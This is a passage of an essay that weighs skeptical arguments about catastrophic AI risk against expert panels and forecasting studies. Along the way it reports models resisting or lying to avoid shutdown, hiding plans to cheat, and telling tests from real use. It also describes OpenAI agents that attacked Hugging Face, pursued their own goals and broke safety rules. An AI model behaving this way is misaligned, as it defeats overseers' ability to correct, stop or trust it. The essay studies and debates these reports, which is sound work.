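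The third premise has a simpler weakness. People may have an opportunity to intervene and not take it, and the conclusion is only that they can prevent disaster. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect them to fail. To conclude that the risk is low, a skeptic also needs some reason to think that companies and governments will act in time.

### What the critics left out

Swoboda and colleagues say that they weren't trying to reproduce anyone's exact views and that they attribute no premise to any particular person. This lets them improve an argument that its author made in one sentence to a journalist. But Gebru, Pinker and the others took no part in the paper, so they couldn't correct a misreading or supply a better premise. A reconstructed argument could therefore fail even if the speaker's own argument doesn't.

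The paper describes the three arguments it tests as the most popular and most frequently cited, but gives no count to support that selection. Two are about how to spend attention and money, and the third is about whether people would step in. None is an argument that machines could not become dangerous. The paper therefore leaves out LeCun's claim that AI won't seek power and Mueller's doubts about general intelligence, though both are common in the press and would mean the risk itself is lower if they were right.

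Risto Uuk's job at the Future of Life Institute matters a little more here than it did for the list of sources, because the paper uses the institute's pause letter twice. It first cites the letter as an example of using a checkpoint, then cites the fact that no lab paused as evidence that labs won't act responsibly. The labs' response is public knowledge, so the point stands. Still, a skeptic might have noted that the labs could have refused because they thought the pause was a bad idea, rather than because they couldn't cooperate.

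The seven authors invite other academics to challenge or refine their reconstructions. Thorstad is well placed to respond because his blog post supplied part of the Distraction Argument and he already publishes in philosophy journals.

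## Skeptics in expert panels and forecasting studies

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed other people's arguments without involving them. An expert panel can have skeptics and worried researchers work on the same draft, and a forecasting study can require both groups to give numerical forecasts. Governments and the United Nations have set up panels on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run a tournament and a follow-up study on catastrophic risk.

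### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and an interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared the following May. Sixteen people wrote it, with help from senior advisers. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated an Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on the scope and then on a full draft. Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach agreement with the panelists, and those who still disagreed could have their objections printed at the back.

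Bengio had the final say, so the panel couldn't stop publication. But its objections could change the text or go on the record, so this was a mild form of formal review in the sense used here.

Only one panelist, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, recorded objections in the interim edition. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and might give policymakers the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to include more on AI's effects on information, education and democracy, and on assessing its impact on human rights before deployment.

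Seoighe's second point resembles the complaint that extinction distracts from present harms, but he didn't say that losing control of AI was implausible. No other panelist went on record with that view either. This is only weak evidence that none of them held it. Governments chose the panelists, and some were officials rather than AI researchers. A skeptic might also have persuaded the writers to soften a passage and then had nothing left to object to.

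Some of the people in this debate were senior advisers, including Arvind Narayanan, Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take the 2023 survey of AI researchers because of its questions about extinction. The advisers weren't asked for a probability for the interim edition, which may have made it easier for the three to work on the same document. The edition carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of any particular individual, so being listed as advisers doesn't show that they agreed with it. Only panelists had the option of a printed dissent, so readers can't tell what Narayanan thought of the pages on loss of control.

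Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. This rule presumably excluded LeCun, who worked at Meta, along with any worried researchers at other companies. The reference list marks work by AI companies with an asterisk.

### What the report says about losing control

The interim edition concluded that experts disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were and when they might happen. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), described the disagreement in more detail. It defined loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the likelihood modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention.

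Experts agreed more about the AI of the time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the report's finding of a broad consensus that existing systems lacked the abilities to pose this risk. According to Newsday, Bengio said the roughly 100 contributing experts disagreed about when AI would surpass people at various tasks and what would follow.

This is a fair description of the dispute. The UK government says that the report deliberately included different views and highlighted areas of dissent. However, the 2025 summary describes the three positions without indicating which has the best support, so someone who calls loss of control implausible can find that view in an official report without learning whether it held up under scrutiny.

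Part of the difficulty is that such a panel weighs published research. If the best-known dismissals are op-eds and interviews, the panel has little to weigh on that side beyond the fact that some experts hold the opinion. Bengio seems to have wanted more evaluation. In a note on the interim edition, he said he expected the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling research was, given its methods.

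The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that in tests, AI had become better at things that could undermine human control. Some models could distinguish a test from real use, and some had learned to hide plans to cheat. But the report found "insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether and how these abilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control. It also notes a lack of detailed models of how a loss of control would happen, and says there is no agreed point at which a system would be dangerous enough for the law to require safeguards.

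That judgment gives some support to skeptics who say the case for catastrophe is unproven, but it does not support the claim that the risk is negligible.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. UN Secretary-General Guterres said they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 in a recorded vote requested by the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

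Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The other members include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher; Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of technology; and machine learning researchers such as Bernhard Schölkopf. Ng, LeCun, Etzioni, Walsh, Mitchell, Narayanan, Kapoor and Mueller are not members. Some of the panel's 40 members may well be skeptics, but its first report doesn't say who disagreed with what. The report calls its contents a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point.

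The two panels have separate founders but are not fully independent of each other, so their agreement doesn't count as two separate confirmations. Besides Bengio, at least three members of the UN panel worked on the interim safety report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Teresa Ludermir as a senior adviser and Balaraman Ravindran as a member of its advisory panel. Amandeep Gill, who represented the UN on that advisory panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The UN panel also relies on the 2026 safety report, which appears twice in its reference list.

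The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July 2026, after three months of work that included a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that there was therefore no guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Most skeptics could accept that statement, since hardly any technology comes with such a guarantee.

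Some of the report's sourcing is thin on the points that skeptics dispute. One passage says that methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped and cites only *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The claim may be right, but a 2015 paper can't establish the state of research in 2026. The report also says that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down, citing a 2024 survey of AI deception. That survey predates the experiments in which clear instructions stopped o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown, which a skeptical reviewer would surely have wanted the report to mention.

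The UN panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements, but its report, unlike the 2025 safety report, doesn't set out the range of expert opinion on loss of control. It lists seven examples of subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and its use to make biological weapons. The list omits loss of control, even though the safety report had found the evidence on it insufficient five months earlier. The panel also can't consider military AI, because the General Assembly limited it to civilian matters. Narayanan and Kapoor left out military AI too, though it is one of the more obvious ways AI might contribute to killing a great many people.

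### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject with *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a short brief on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The panel wrote that the incident combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Its first lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do.

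The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This is a good rule for both sides, and a confident dismissal breaks it by treating uncertainty as reassurance. The panel used more dramatic language in its announcement, declaring that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) put that claim at the top of its story. Seoighe's complaint about tone would apply here too.

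The brief also defines loss of control as any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is broader than the 2025 safety report's definition. The July attack is at least close to a loss of control under the brief's definition, because for several days the agents did things that nobody had authorized. It wasn't one under the 2025 definition, because people stopped the agents and so clearly had a way to regain control. A skeptic and a worried researcher could therefore agree on the facts of the attack and still disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

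The panel has since moved on to what countries need to benefit from AI, the subject of its November brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (2026) describes.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Neither panel gives a probability of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for one in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The rest were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting short-term world events.

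Participants forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded accuracy and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Op-ed writers have no such incentive, because an op-ed can succeed by persuading readers without informing them better.

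After months of discussion with incentives to persuade, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2026). The two groups had moved only slightly closer together.

The superforecasters are probably the best-qualified skeptics anyone has assembled, at least in forecasting skill. Yet their estimate of 0.38% is about one chance in 260, which few people would call negligible when the outcome is everyone's death. It is also 38 times the 0.01% break-even probability in the earlier example of a precaution against an AI catastrophe.

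Narayanan and Kapoor's point about rare events also applies to superforecasters, so their 0.38% shouldn't be treated as precise. But their track record gives some reason to take their general caution about dramatic predictions seriously.

### Pairing skeptics with worried experts

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out why the two groups disagreed. It recruited 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, and had them read background material and discuss the question at length. The institute calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

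The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. The gap is partly due to the institute choosing people who disagreed strongly, so neither figure represents a wider population. Neither group moved much toward the other. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reports that the disagreement didn't come from a lack of information or of contact with opposing views. This counts against Field's suggestion, drawn from a survey, that many skeptics don't know the arguments, since the skeptics in this study stayed skeptical after hearing them from people who believed them.

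The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that some AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR's early 2026 finding about rogue deployments is neither a clear yes nor a clear no. The participants expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

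Most of the gap came from different expectations about the more distant future and a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a range of outcomes that included lesser disasters. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that period.

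These skeptics thought that AI could go very badly, but probably not in this century. That resembles Ng's position in 2015, and Russell's reply to Ng about Mars applies to it as well. But the skeptics put numbers on their view, so a critic can see how much of it is about timing and how much is about whether AI is dangerous at all.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by Josh Rosenberg and others, seems to report this study. It appeared in *Risk Analysis* with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration. Referees could judge how well the institute had run the study, but not whether the 0.12% forecast was closer to the truth than the 20% forecast.

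### Forecasts that people can now check

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more so than experts.

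The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results that AI achieved. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY asks questions about long passages of text. The first three rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

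| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Both groups did badly, though four questions on one subject are a small sample.

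The four results are also less independent than they look. On each row, the experts gave the result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four surprises were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. It is safer to count them as one or two surprises, which favour the experts' view by perhaps 3 to 1 or 10 to 1. That should still matter to anyone who relied on the superforecasters' expectation of slow progress.

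### Why this doesn't settle the forecast for 2100

A forecast of extinction from AI combines at least two judgments: the chance that people will build AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the chance that such AI would then do so. If a superforecaster put the first at 38% by 2100 and the second at 1%, multiplying them would give a 0.38% chance of extinction.

The results in the table show that this forecaster underestimated the pace of AI progress, so the 38% should go up. But even if it went up to 100%, the chance of extinction would be only 1%, compared with the experts' median of 3%. To reach 3%, the forecaster would also have to raise the second number, which depends on whether powerful AI would seek control, whether people could stop it and how hard it is to kill everyone. A score on a mathematics test gives almost no evidence about these questions.

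The two numbers are partly connected, though. If the forecaster chose 1% partly because people would have fifty years to develop safeguards, and now expects them to have ten, the 1% should rise too. An error about the near future is also a reason to trust the forecaster's judgment about AI somewhat less, including the judgment that it would be easy to control.

These results also don't show that people who worry about catastrophe are right. Someone could predict AI's test scores perfectly and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone, and the experts in the tournament did not predict the scores well. Etzioni's 2016 poll had a similar limitation because it covered only dates.

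The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks several hundred experts for forecasts about AI. Repeating questions that can be answered within a few years should make it easier to see whose expectations about progress deserve trust, but forecasts about 2100 will still be hard to judge.

Neither study has done much to test the best-known skeptics in machine learning. The institute's summaries describe participants only by group, so they don't show whether any famous skeptic took part. In the paired study, the concerned participants were all experts in their subjects, while the skeptics were mainly superforecasters. The skeptical side therefore mostly lacked people who could argue, as LeCun does, from knowledge of how engineers might build the machines. A second study could recruit machine learning researchers for both sides. Ng and LeCun could start with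 the question of whether an AI system will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down before 2030, instead of estimating the probability of extinction, which some skeptics think is meaningless.
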